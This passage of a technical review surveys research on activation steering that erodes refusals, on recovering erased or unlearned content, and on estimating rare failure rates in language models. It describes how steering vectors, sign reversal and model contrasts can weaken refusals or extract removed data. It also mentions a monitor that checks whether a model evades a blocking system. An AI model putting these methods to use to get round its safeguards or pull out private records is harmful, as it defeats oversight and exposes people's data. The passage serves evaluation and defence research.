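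The steered models gave harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned ones in every case. Llama's result is the most surprising, because fine-tuning had made it slightly less likely to give harmful answers. The strength of the steering may explain the gap. Cao and colleagues multiplied the average difference several times over, which exaggerated the effect of fine-tuning, much as amplification does with logits. In Qwen3.5 27B, the unmultiplied vector produced harmful answers to only 0.3% of requests. As they increased the strength, the rate peaked at 37% and then fell to zero at the highest strength, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count.

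Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the harm depends on what the fine-tuning taught. The vector therefore added information from a different model to the one being steered. The experiment shows that a vector derived from coding prompts can have wide effects, but it doesn't show that the original model already had a suppressed tendency toward the harmful behavior.

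The term "emergent misalignment" in the study's title usually refers to models that behave badly in response to ordinary, open-ended questions. Both of the study's benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so they measure a broad loss of refusal instead. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied misalignment closer to the usual sense in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They analyzed a model that became broadly misaligned from training on inaccurate health information. Adding one feature to a separate, well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53%, the largest effect of any feature they tested. They call this feature "provocative" because it responds to heated political writing. It also made a model more likely to endorse users' beliefs when it shouldn't, so pushing a model toward a more extreme tone can have several undesirable effects at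 once.

### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Li and colleagues tested the overlap explanation directly by removing the refusal component from each steering vector before adding it:

v⊥ = v − r(rᵀv)

That component does not seem to be responsible for the whole effect, because harmful compliance did not return to its unsteered level. The average change in compliance shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. For example, the change for Qwen2.5 14B under one type of attack fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

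This combination is puzzling because the cosine with r predicted the effect so well. Li and colleagues suggest that r may be only one of several directions involved in refusal, and that a vector that opposes one tends to oppose the others. They also suggest that later layers may recreate the component after its removal. Either way, the measured refusal direction seems to be a good indicator of the problem but only a modest part of its cause.

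In August 2026, two members of the same group tried learning which direction to remove. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, treat this as a constrained optimization problem:

minimize L_safety, subject to L_effect ≤ ε_e and L_false ≤ ε_f

L_safety measures how much less probability the steered model gives to typical refusal words on harmful prompts than the unsteered model does. L_effect measures how much the model's predictions with the repaired vector differ from those with the original vector on prompts about the intended trait. L_false measures any increase in refusal words on harmless prompts. ε_e and ε_f are the maximum acceptable values of L_effect and L_false. During training, a constraint's weight rises while the current direction violates it and falls once the direction satisfies it.

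The tests covered three traits in three models, using plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack. The table shows the average percentage of requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

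The repair worked about as well on attacks that were not used in the training. It kept 88% of the intended effect in Qwen2.5 14B and slightly strengthened the effect in the other two models. False refusals did not increase on ordinary instructions, but on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, they rose by up to about 4 points compared with the original vector. Without the constraints, the optimization raised one Llama model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts by about 50 points.

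Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part. The results support the claim that a developer can keep most of the benefit without most of the harm. They are weaker evidence that the repair only removes a harmful component, because that would have returned both Qwen models to their original level of safety, and both became safer than they had been without any steering. The safety objective rewards extra refusals, so the repaired vectors probably also strengthen refusal.

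The study also found that adding and subtracting the same vector could have similar effects on safety. In the Qwen models, the repaired vectors reduced harmful compliance under several attacks whether the researchers added or subtracted them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the original vectors often increased it either way. This suggests that steering does more than shift activations along a refusal direction, because then a vector that made a model safer when added would make it less safe when subtracted.

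A simpler fix is to include harmful prompts when constructing the vector. Xiong and colleagues tried this for their compliance vector and report that it reduced the model's safety less while still preventing needless refusals, though they describe the test as preliminary.

### Accidental and deliberate loss of safety

These repairs help a deployer keep a steered model safe, but they don't stop a user who has the weights and wants fewer refusals, because that user can choose the vector. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that even a vector designed to improve safety may increase unsafe behavior if someone reverses its sign. Korznikov and colleagues show that someone trying to weaken refusals can do much better than chance.

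The studies answer different questions. Arditi and colleagues measured the effect of targeting refusal itself. Xiong and colleagues assumed that the developer controls the vector and users can only send prompts, so their figures are the most relevant to accidental harm in a hosted product. Cao and colleagues used vectors from models deliberately trained on bad examples, which a careful deployer would have little reason to do.

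The obvious precaution against accidental harm is to test the model as it will run. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests, with and without steering, whenever the vector, its strength or the layers change. The vector's benefits also need testing. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) used one fixed strength for each steering method, as a deployer probably would. On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, a mean-difference vector raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 58% to 84% but did not change the 13B version's accuracy. A vector constructed another way lowered the 7B model's accuracy to 28%.

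## Whether the behavior was recovered or supplied by the setting

When a suppressed behavior returns under a changed setting, people usually conclude that the tuned model had kept it. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The tuned model does not show the behavior at normal settings.
2. It does show the behavior under the changed setting.
3. The change carried no information about the behavior.
4. Therefore, the tuned model had kept the behavior.

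The conclusion that a setting recovered a behavior assumes that the setting did not supply the missing information, and this assumption is easy to leave unstated. If someone types a phone number the model was trained to forget into the prompt and the model repeats it, nothing has been recovered. A steering vector or a reference model can also supply the answer, which is much harder to notice.

### Checking the premises

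A tuned model sometimes still shows the behavior that training was meant to suppress, and this is easy to check. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied six erasure methods to 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Before trying to bring a concept back, they checked that it was gone. In 21% of 15,600 cases, the original model drew the concept properly and the erased model still drew it. They dropped 11 of the 78 combinations of method and concept because too few usable cases remained. In language models, tests that use only greedy decoding can suggest that a behavior is gone when it isn't, because they miss answers that ordinary sampling would reveal.

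Whether a behavior counts as recovered depends on how researchers detect it. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to recognize the style of Georges Seurat, who painted in small dots. In one model from which the style had been erased, their intervention brought it back in 94% of test images. When they added "a pointillist painting" to the classifier's possible labels, the figure fell to 19%. For the original model's Seurat pictures, it fell only from 88% to 75%. The intervention therefore brought back mostly dots, and little else that the classifier associated with Seurat.

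The premise that the change carried no information fails most often. A useful test is whether someone could have made the change without getting the behavior from another source. Amplifying toward a reference model that shows the behavior, adding a steering vector made from such a model, and using guidance from a classifier trained on the concept all fail this test. Lu and colleagues also used inputs that a program had optimized until the erased model drew the concept, and such an input can contain a description of the target.

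Raising the temperature or adding random noise doesn't supply the behavior, but selecting the best result afterward may. Choosing one output out of k can convey up to log₂ k bits of information, which is about 4.6 bits for the best of 24 pictures and 7 bits for the best of 128 answers. If an author's genre is one of ten equally likely genres, naming it takes only 3.3 bits. Someone who already knows the genre could therefore "extract" it from a model that guesses at random, by picking out the correct guess. Specifying a random ten-digit number takes about 33 bits, so if the right one turns up in 128 draws, luck is not a plausible explanation.

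Even when all three premises are true, the conclusion can be false. Ordinary sampling adds no information about TOFU's fictitious authors, but a model retrained without data on them still had a 0.622 probability of answering a typical question correctly at least once in 128 tries. A tuned model that does the same may also be right by chance. The argument needs the further premise that a model without the behavior would not have produced it under the same change.

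### Extracting data from a model that never saw them

Retraining a model without certain data is the usual standard for removing that data. In *Breaking the Gold Standard* (later renamed *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*), Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that releasing a retrained model can nevertheless make the removed data easier to extract. Their method needs predictions from both the retrained model and the earlier one.

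They assume that training on the removed data had moved the model part of the way from the retrained model's predictions toward the distribution of the removed text, q. If λ is the fraction of the way, then, leaving out constants,

log p_earlier = (1 − λ) log p_retrained + λ log q

Solving for q gives

log q = log p_retrained + w (log p_earlier − log p_retrained), where w = 1/λ

This is logit-difference amplification with the earlier model as the reference and α = w − 1. Since λ is less than 1, α is greater than 0, so the program extrapolates past the earlier model, away from the retrained one. As in contrastive decoding, it excludes tokens to which the earlier model assigns very low probability.

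Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two small pretrained models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, on each of three datasets. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the pretrained models on the same data minus a random tenth. To test for extraction, they supplied the first half of each removed sentence, or the question for TOFU, and counted how often greedy decoding reproduced the rest exactly. The table gives the percentages.

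| Removed text | Model | Retrained model alone | Earlier model alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (MUSE) | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News articles (MUSE) | Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Fictitious authors (TOFU) | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Fictitious authors (TOFU) | Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers (WMDP) | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers (WMDP) | Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

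A repeat of the test used 1,000 invented patient records to simulate a medical model. The retrained model reproduced none of the removed records exactly, while the earlier model reproduced 14% and the combination reproduced 21%.

The retrained Phi-1.5 in the first row was fine-tuned without the news articles. The pretrained model might conceivably have seen some of them, since the researchers did not repeat the original pretraining, but this is unlikely because the articles date from after August 2023. The retrained model reproduced almost none of the articles on its own, but seemed to reproduce more than a fifth under a changed setting. By the usual argument, this increase would show that the model had kept the articles.

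The information about the articles came from the earlier model. The retrained model contributed a prediction of how each sentence would continue without knowledge of the article. Suppose the earlier model gives a common word a probability of 40% and the word that was actually in the article 30%. Greedy decoding from that model alone picks the common word. The retrained model gives the common word 50% and the article's word 5%. At α = 1, the program squares the earlier model's probabilities and divides by the retrained model's, so the common word gets a weight of 0.32 and the article's word gets 1.8. Greedy decoding now picks the article's word, because the earlier model, which had learned from the article, gives it six times the probability that the retrained model does.

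The results for different amounts of training fit this explanation. The more thoroughly the earlier model had memorized the articles, the more it could reproduce without the contrast and the less the contrast added. On the news articles, Llama 2 already reproduced 38.4%, and the contrast raised this by only 5.4 percentage points.

If contrasting an original model with an unlearned one brings back forgotten text, contrasting the original with a model retrained without that text would probably bring back much of it too. Only the difference between the two results could count against the unlearning method.

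### Adding directions taken from the original model

Shi and colleagues first checked that a concept was gone, then tested whether a steering vector could bring it back. They call the test procedure SAE-Audit, named after the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that break activations down into features.

They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog on the same sidewalk. They ran the original and erased models on both prompts and selected 30 features, ten at each of three places in the network, that distinguished cats from dogs in the original model but did so less after erasure. They computed a direction from the differences in the original model's values for these features and added it to the erased model's activations at every step and every position in the image. They used the same direction for every prompt, chose the strength on one type of scene and tested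 it on another. As a control, they gave the same values to other features chosen at random.

The table shows the percentage of test images in which a classifier detected the concept, with the random control in parentheses. Each percentage is based on 16 to 40 images. The table gives results for the more successful of the two methods tried for choosing the places in the network.

| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
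|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Truck | 96 (4) | 79 (8) | 62 (0) |
| Cat | 74 (0) | 10 (0) | 76 (0) |
| Seurat | 94 (0) | 55 (0) | 78 (0) |
| Van Gogh | 12 (0) | 0 (0) | 15 (0) |
| Monet | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Pikachu | 9 (3) | 3 (0) | 0 (0) |

Across all six methods, objects and nudity met the researchers' criterion for recovery in 26 of 28 combinations, compared with 14 of 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

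The random control rules out the explanation that any large disturbance makes an erased model draw bicycles. Vectors made for a different concept did little better than random ones. With one way of choosing the places, they brought back the target in 4% of images on average, compared with 40% for the right vectors. But these results don't show whether the erased model still had the concept or the vector supplied it, because in either case we would expect the right vector to work and the others to fail.

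Some evidence suggests that the setting supplied the behavior. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers added the cat vector while the prompt asked for a dog, and a classifier found a cat in 29 of 40 images. It found a cat in two images without the vector and in three with a random vector. The cat vector represents the difference between cats and dogs, so perhaps it's unsurprising that it turns dogs into cats, but it clearly carries the idea of a cat by itself. When the prompt asked for a truck, the vector added a cat to only five of 40 images.

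The researchers also made vectors from features that erasure had left intact. These brought back the concept in only 4% of images on average, compared with 22% for vectors made from weakened features. The intervention therefore worked by putting back what erasure had weakened, but this comparison doesn't show whether it restored a faint signal or replaced a missing one.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that both the features and the vector carry information from the original model, and they leave three explanations open. Erasure may have weakened a signal that the rest of the network can still use. It may have blocked one route to the concept, such as the one from the prompt, so that a vector added past that point bypasses the block. Or the erased model may build the concept from the information the features and vector supply. In the first two cases the model kept something specific to the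 concept, but in the third it may have kept only a general ability to generate images.

The erased model must have contributed something, because the vector is the same at every position in the image and so can't specify where a cat's ears go. Three people judged images from the model that had cats erased with UCE. They recognized a cat in 12 of 20 images with the vector and two of 20 with a random one. At least two judges agreed that the cat was recognizable and the rest of the scene matched the prompt in ten of the 20 images with the vector, compared with one for the random control. But a model that retained nothing about cats might still assemble one from what it had learned about dogs and tigers, and this experiment can't exclude that.

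The 100% result for bicycles is less convincing than it looks. The test prompts described a person with a bicycle, and the original and erased models almost always drew the person. At the setting that gave 100%, a detector found a person in only 1% of the images because repeated bicycle frames had filled the picture. For ESD-x, only one of the 28 images passed the researchers' test for keeping the scene.

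The zero scores for Monet are equally weak evidence that the style was gone. When the researchers skipped the sparse autoencoder and added the full average difference in activations, the classifier detected Monet in 88% of the ESD-u model's images, compared with only 47% of the original model's images for the same prompts. A model that has recovered a style should not score higher than the original, and these images had Monet's brushwork without his composition.

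The researchers describe the main results as exploratory because they had seen some test images before settling parts of the method. They then rebuilt the cat experiment for UCE, fixed every choice in advance and generated 48 new images. The classifier found a cat in seven with the vector and none with the random control. This was below their threshold for recovery, but the classifier found a cat in only 21 with the original model, so the new scenes were also harder.

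### Controls for a convincing claim

The most important control is a model that never learned the behavior. If the changed setting produces the behavior there too, seeing it in the tuned model is not evidence that training left it in place. The extraction experiments above were in effect this control for contrasts between two models, and the behavior did appear.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also got a positive result, with image classifiers, in *Suppression or Deletion*. They used 12 methods to make a classifier forget one class, such as birds. To bring the class back, they also used a sparse autoencoder, but they set the bird features separately for each image, starting from the original model's values for that image. They multiplied the difference between the two models' values by ten, which pushes the features far past their original values. The classifier recognized birds again for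 most of the 12 methods.

One of the 12 methods was retraining without birds. The retrained model's accuracy on birds rose from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that it had inherited bird features from its pretraining on a much larger collection of images. This is plausible because they retrained only from that point. But the original model had already identified the bird in each picture, so the intervention may have passed that answer to the retrained model. Such a large push may also have moved the activations away from all nine classes the model was retrained on, leaving "bird" as the only label. Random changes of the same size would have helped test this, but the study doesn't include them.

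A score of 100% for another unlearning method is weak evidence about that method when retraining scores 99%. A few methods did resist, most clearly one that resets whole layers, which stayed at 0%. So the supplied values are not enough by themselves, and the later layers must also be able to use them.

Researchers can apply a random change of the same size to measure how much the disturbance does without any information about the target. Those who train small classifiers to read a model's activations have long used a similar control. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes Hewitt and Liang's proposal to also train such classifiers on random labels, to see how much they can learn without help from the concept. Steering needs random controls because random vectors can weaken refusals too. In a small test on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer image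 model, Shi and colleagues detected an erased dog breed in 11 of 48 images with the right vector, compared with 8 with a random vector and 6 with no vector.

When a random change does bring a behavior back, however, it is unusually good evidence that the model had kept that behavior. Random vectors brought back bicycles in seven of 16 images from a model that had undergone the erasure method SDErasure. The vectors carried no information about bicycles, so the bicycles must have come from the erased model. The erasure seems to have been weak, since the classifier already gave the erased model's images an average score of 0.40, not far below its cutoff of 0.6.

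The best way to satisfy the premise about information is to use a setting that has no access to the target. The table shows which kinds of settings can meet this control and the two before it.

| Setting | Model that never learned the behavior | Change of equal size unrelated to the target | No target information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Yes | Temperature is already such a change | Yes, unless someone selects outputs by how well they match the target |
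| Contrast between two models | Yes, in place of the tuned model | Yes, with a model tuned on something else | Not if the reference model shows the behavior |
| Guidance | Yes | Yes, with an unrelated pair of prompts | Yes, if the prompts don't describe the answer; not with a classifier trained on the target |
| Activation steering | Only if the vector has the same meaning in both models | Yes, with random vectors | Not when adding a vector from a model that shows the behavior; scaling comes closer |

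The first control is hardest to apply to steering. Two models trained separately from scratch may represent cats along different directions, so a vector that works in one could be meaningless in the other. A negative result would then show only that the vector didn't fit the second model. Starting both models from the same pretrained weights avoids much of this problem, but those weights may already contain the behavior.

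Scaling doesn't add values from another model, but the researcher still has to choose a direction and may need the original model to find it. Choosing a direction contributes much less to the output than adding a vector that can produce a cat from a prompt about a dog.

A setting with adjustable strength can also be tested at several strengths. If it magnifies a weak tendency, the behavior should become gradually more common as the strength rises, at least until the output starts to break down. In an early version of the cat experiment, 50% of images passed a lenient test at one strength, 3% at four times that strength and 40% at eight times. The test counted images that barely resembled a cat, which may explain the pattern, but testing only one strength would have been very misleading. Even a smooth rise is only modest evidence of recovery, because adding more of a vector that supplies the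 behavior would also produce one.

Finally, the output has to be coherent, and a classifier's score alone can't establish that. Among the images that missed the cutoff for Van Gogh, some of the highest-scoring were nearly uniform orange fields. People should look at a random sample of outputs, including some from the random control, without knowing which is which. This check works with any of these settings, though researchers may have to lower the setting's strength before the output makes sense.

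### Whether the distinction matters

One might object that it doesn't matter whether the behavior was recovered or supplied. If someone obtains a patient's medical record, the patient is harmed equally whether the record came from the tuned model or from the model used for contrast.

The distinction matters for judging the training method. Retraining had already left out the extracted news articles, but a developer who blamed it for the extraction might look for a method that removes them more thoroughly. A method that lowered the articles' probability further would increase the contrast between the models and could make extraction easier.

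Judging unlearning methods only by how well they resist recovery can also favor those that suppress the forgotten text too much. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares unlearned models with one retrained without that text. For the same amount of forgetting, gradient ascent and NPO ended up about twice as far from the retrained model as methods that try to restore its predictions. Like RULE, they made the forgotten text much less likely than it would be for a model that never saw it, so they might still do well in a test of whether the text comes back.

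When judging a release, whether users can get everything they need to produce the behavior matters more than where the behavior comes from. Someone who needs the original image model to make a bicycle vector could use that model to draw the bicycle, so the erased model adds little risk. In the news article case, however, people who had saved the earlier Phi-1.5 could already extract 10.1% of the removed passages, and publishing the retrained model would let them extract 22.4%, even though the retrained model was never trained on those passages.

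## Estimating how often the behavior occurs at normal settings

Amplification can show that a model is still capable of a suppressed behavior, but not how often the behavior occurs at normal settings. Goodfire warned that amplified samples overstate the frequency. In the insecure-code experiment, 12% of answers failed at α = 4.5, while a sample of 2,000 answers at normal settings usually contained no failures. A developer deciding whether to deploy the tuned model needs to know whether it fails once in a thousand answers or once in a billion.

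### What zero failures shows

If a model gives n answers without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)^n, is 5%. For 2,000 answers without a failure, the limit is 0.15%, so a service that gets a million such requests a day might produce anywhere from none to about 1,500 failures a day.

Finding no failures in two samples also doesn't show which of two very small rates is lower. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that if the probability is far below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, the sample average is almost always zero, whether the true value is 10^−10 or 10^−20. Reichherzer and colleagues had this problem with their secure-code model. Neither the reference model nor the tuned model produced any failures, so they couldn't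 tell whether the tuning had helped. Finding out by ordinary sampling took a few hundred thousand answers.

Measuring how often a failure occurs requires many more answers than seeing it once. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) makes this point about memorized text. If the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, about 300,000 answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 10 million.

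### How ALE chooses where to measure

In October 2026, Reichherzer and colleagues introduced a more efficient method called Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE). It measures the failure rate at a strength where failures are common, then extrapolates to the rates for the reference model (α = 0) and the tuned model (α = −1).

The amplification step uses the logit-difference amplification formula with α above 0, which reverses what tuning did. The strength α needs to be high enough to produce enough failures to count, but not so high that nearly every answer fails. Because the failure rate can't go above 100%, a rate near that limit is a poor guide to what happens at lower strengths.

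ALE generates a small batch of answers at each strength, 128 in the main example, and then calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the amplified model from the reference model. It doesn't have a judge label each answer as a failure or not, because doing so at many strengths would use up the savings.

This divergence can stand in for the failure rate under a simplifying assumption. Suppose amplification changed only how often the model fails, and left the mix of failing answers and the mix of acceptable answers as they were. If q is the reference model's failure rate and P the amplified model's, the divergence would be

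D = P log(P/q) + (1 − P) log[(1 − P)/(1 − q)]

Once every answer fails, P = 1 and D levels off at −log q. One could calculate q from the height of this plateau, and then calculate P at any lower strength from the value of D at that strength.

In practice, amplification also changes which answers the model writes, so the plateau is not a reliable measure of q. Reichherzer and colleagues use the calculated rates only to see the shape of the curve. They look for a stretch where the logarithm of the rate rises in a straight line and choose the α at its upper end, which has the most failures. In the secure-code example, this was α = 4.5.

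### Getting a rate and a slope from one batch

ALE then draws about 1,000 new answers at the chosen strength and labels them. The share that fail gives the failure rate at that strength. To extrapolate, ALE also needs the slope, which is how fast the logarithm of the rate changes with α. It can get the slope from the failing answers it already has, without the labeled batches at several strengths that this would normally require.

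Each answer y has a score, which is the slope of its own log-probability:

G(y) = d/dα log p_α(y)

If an answer has a score of 2, raising α by 0.01 makes the answer about 2% more likely. To calculate the score, the program takes each token's d, the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, subtracts the average d over all the tokens the amplified model might have written there, and adds up the results. Generating the answer already required all of these numbers.

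Reichherzer and colleagues prove that the slope of the log failure rate equals the mean score among failures:

d/dα log P(α) = E[G(y) | y fails]

The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so its percentage growth is the average of their percentage growths, weighted by each answer's share of that sum. Sampling from the amplified model produces failing answers in those proportions. An unweighted average over the sampled failures therefore estimates the percentage growth of the failure rate.

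Suppose only two failing answers are possible, with probabilities of 0.6% and 0.4% and scores of 1 and 3.5. Raising α by 0.01 adds 0.006 percentage points to the first probability and 0.014 to the second. The total rises from 1% to 1.02%, a relative increase of 2%, so the slope is 0.02/0.01 = 2. The probability-weighted average of the scores is also 2.

If the log-rate is a straight line with slope s, the rate at another strength β is

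P(β) = P(α) exp[(β − α)s]

With a failure rate of 1% at α = 3 and a slope of 2, the reference model's estimated failure rate at normal settings is 1% × e^−6, or about 2.5 in 100,000. For the tuned model it is 1% × e^−8, or about 3.4 in 1,000,000. Ordinary sampling would need almost 900,000 answers from the tuned model for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

However, errors grow with the distance extrapolated. If the true slope were 2.2, the tuned model's rate would be 1.5 in 1,000,000, less than half the estimate.

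### Reweighting the same failures

The same batch also gives a second estimate by importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. The program samples from a distribution in which the event is common and corrects for having done so:

P̂(β) = (1/n) Σ p_β(y) / p_α(y), summed over the failing answers

If the tuned model is a thousandth as likely as the amplified model to write a particular failing answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This gives the correct rate on average, without assuming a straight-line trend, as long as the amplified model can write every failure that the tuned model can. But a batch of practical size may miss failures that the amplified model rarely writes, even if they make up most of the tuned model's failures.

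The two-answer example shows why a second estimate is useful. If both scores stayed constant down to α = −1, the first answer's probability would fall to about 1.1 in 10,000 and the second's would almost vanish. The straight-line estimate is 3.4 in 1,000,000, about 33 times too low, because the slope at α = 3 depends heavily on an answer that contributes almost nothing at α = −1. Importance sampling would be much more accurate here, because a batch of 1,024 answers would contain about six copies of the first answer, and each would get the correct weight.

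ALE reports the extrapolated estimate and uses importance sampling as a check.

### How accurate the estimates were

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on versions of Qwen3-8B trained to write secure code. They compared its estimates with rates they had measured directly from up to 200,000 ordinary answers. Each of the 41 targets was a failure rate for one model on one prompt. Of these, 29 concerned single expressions, such as the comparison of two secret values, and 12 concerned complete functions from CWEval, a benchmark that runs tests to check whether code works and is secure.

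The extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement for 37 of the 41 targets, including some with rates of a few in 100,000. Each estimate used a batch of 1,024 labeled answers, plus the unlabeled ones. When the researchers instead labeled 1,024 ordinary answers, they found no failures for 30 of 49 single-expression targets.

This is good accuracy for such small rates, but the comparison could include only targets with at least five failures in the direct measurement. The method remains untested on rarer failures, where it would save the most work. All the results also come from one model writing short pieces of code. An error of a factor of three also matters more in one direction than the other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates can cause false alarms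 or misdirect an audit.

### Where ALE fails

The failure rates of complete functions were harder to estimate because there are several ways to get a function wrong. The table shows six of the 12 function targets. Both estimates are shown as multiples of the directly measured rate, so a perfect estimate would be 1. Coverage is the share of failures in the direct measurement whose exact program also appeared among the amplified failures.

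| Task and model | Failures measured directly | Extrapolation | Importance sampling | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption setup, tuned | 21 of 175,104 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| File conversion, tuned for 8 steps | 5 of 50,000 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| File conversion, tuned for 9 steps | 8 of 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Encryption setup, reference | 20 of 5,120 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| Key size, tuned | 18 of 200,192 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 94% |
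| Input checking, reference | 148 of 5,120 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 99% |

Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation when coverage was high, but at low coverage its estimates were far off, in one case by a factor of almost 80. Extrapolation was more accurate at low coverage, though some of that success may be luck, since it predicted the rate of one set of failing programs from the scores of another.

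In the file-conversion task, for example, the insecure version of the function uses a loader that lets a malicious file run code. After tuning, all 13 failures in the direct measurements used the safe loader and failed the test only because they didn't catch an error. Reversing the tuning makes the insecure loader more common, but there's no reason to expect missing error handling to increase at the same rate. An auditor wouldn't know this, because calculating coverage requires the large direct sample that ALE is meant to avoid.

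Extrapolation, by contrast, gives estimates that are too high when the log-rate is curved. The curve flattens as the failure rate approaches 100%, so a slope measured there is too shallow. In a task about handling web addresses, 698 of 1,024 answers failed at the chosen strength. Extrapolation would have overestimated the two models' rates by factors of 11 and 71, while importance sampling was within about 6%. ALE now gives no estimate if more than half the batch fails. The researchers added this rule after measuring the reference rates for that task, so they left the case out of the 41 targets.

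More amplification can also make importance sampling less accurate. When the researchers went three units past the strengths that ALE had chosen, the typical error was still a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was too low by a factor of 283. At a slightly lower strength, a single answer had supplied 99.1% of that estimate, and the new batch did not include it. A batch with many failures can therefore still give an estimate that is far too low if it lacks the failure that would contribute most.

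### Logit-path extrapolation

ALE builds on logit-path extrapolation, a method that Pernice and Aranguri published in May 2026. They estimated how often Qwen3 4B complies with harmful requests by blending it with a version whose refusal direction had been removed. In this report's notation, the altered version is at α = 0, the original is at α = −1, and all the measurements lie between them. They labeled answers at several blends, fitted a straight line to the log of the compliance rate for blends where compliance was below 50%, and extended the line to the original model.

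Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. They tried to distinguish requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it wouldn't, and the method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. This task is narrower than measuring a rate, because estimates that were always ten times too high could still rank the requests correctly.

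Reichherzer and colleagues compared the two approaches on their secure-code models, using the same number of labels for each. Estimates from a line fitted to four strengths were typically off by a factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE. ALE also needed unlabeled samples to choose its strength, so it reduced labeling more than computation.

Both methods can miss a type of failure that the less safe model doesn't share. A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives an example. Suppose the original model calls a user a "numbskull" once in 1,000,000 answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, and the less safe model uses only "numbskull" more often. Extrapolation would then give an insult rate of about 1 in 1,000,000, when the true rate is 11 times that.

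### Importance sampling from steered models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made harmful answers common by steering activations along a refusal direction. They then used importance sampling to estimate how often the unsteered model would give such answers. They did this because many refusals that seem reliable fail if the model is sampled enough times. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When each request was sampled 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

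A strongly steered model produces many harmful answers, but the original model may almost never write those answers. To keep the two models close, Angell and colleagues mixed the steered model's token probabilities with the original's and switched entirely to the original model after a set number of tokens. The tokens after the switch have the same probability under both models, so they don't affect an answer's weight. The researchers chose the steering strength, the mix and the switching point using a tenth of the requests.

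The researchers' estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They report estimating rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The match is weaker evidence for rates that low, because the ordinary sample had 10,000 answers per request and would contain only one failure on average. Some estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, are too low for any feasible sample to check.

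Reichherzer and colleagues used this method to choose where to sample, but with amplified models instead of steered ones. On single expressions, its typical error was a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE, but it needed about four times as many labels. They did not test steering, which might produce failures that amplification misses.

Making a steering vector also requires examples of the behavior, which may be hard to get if the behavior is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid needing such examples by adjusting a copy of the model's weights. They use a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event, so training can start before the event has occurred. They tested events with known probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For GPT-2 events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates were typically within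 a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That error would be large for a common event, but an estimate this rough is far more informative than an estimate of zero when the event is so rare.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the failure rate without using a less safe model. The program starts many answers from the original model, each with a weight, and pauses at intervals to group them by the model's activations. It copies partial answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. For example, if it replaces an answer that has a weight of 1 in 100 with ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 1 in 1,000. The total weight of the finished answers that fail estimates the failure rate. This estimate is correct on average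 however the program forms the groups, but poor grouping can make a single estimate very inaccurate.

### What the estimates add to system cards

Developers of leading models often report that a test found no failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model did not try to get around a second model that had blocked one of its actions. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged nothing at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

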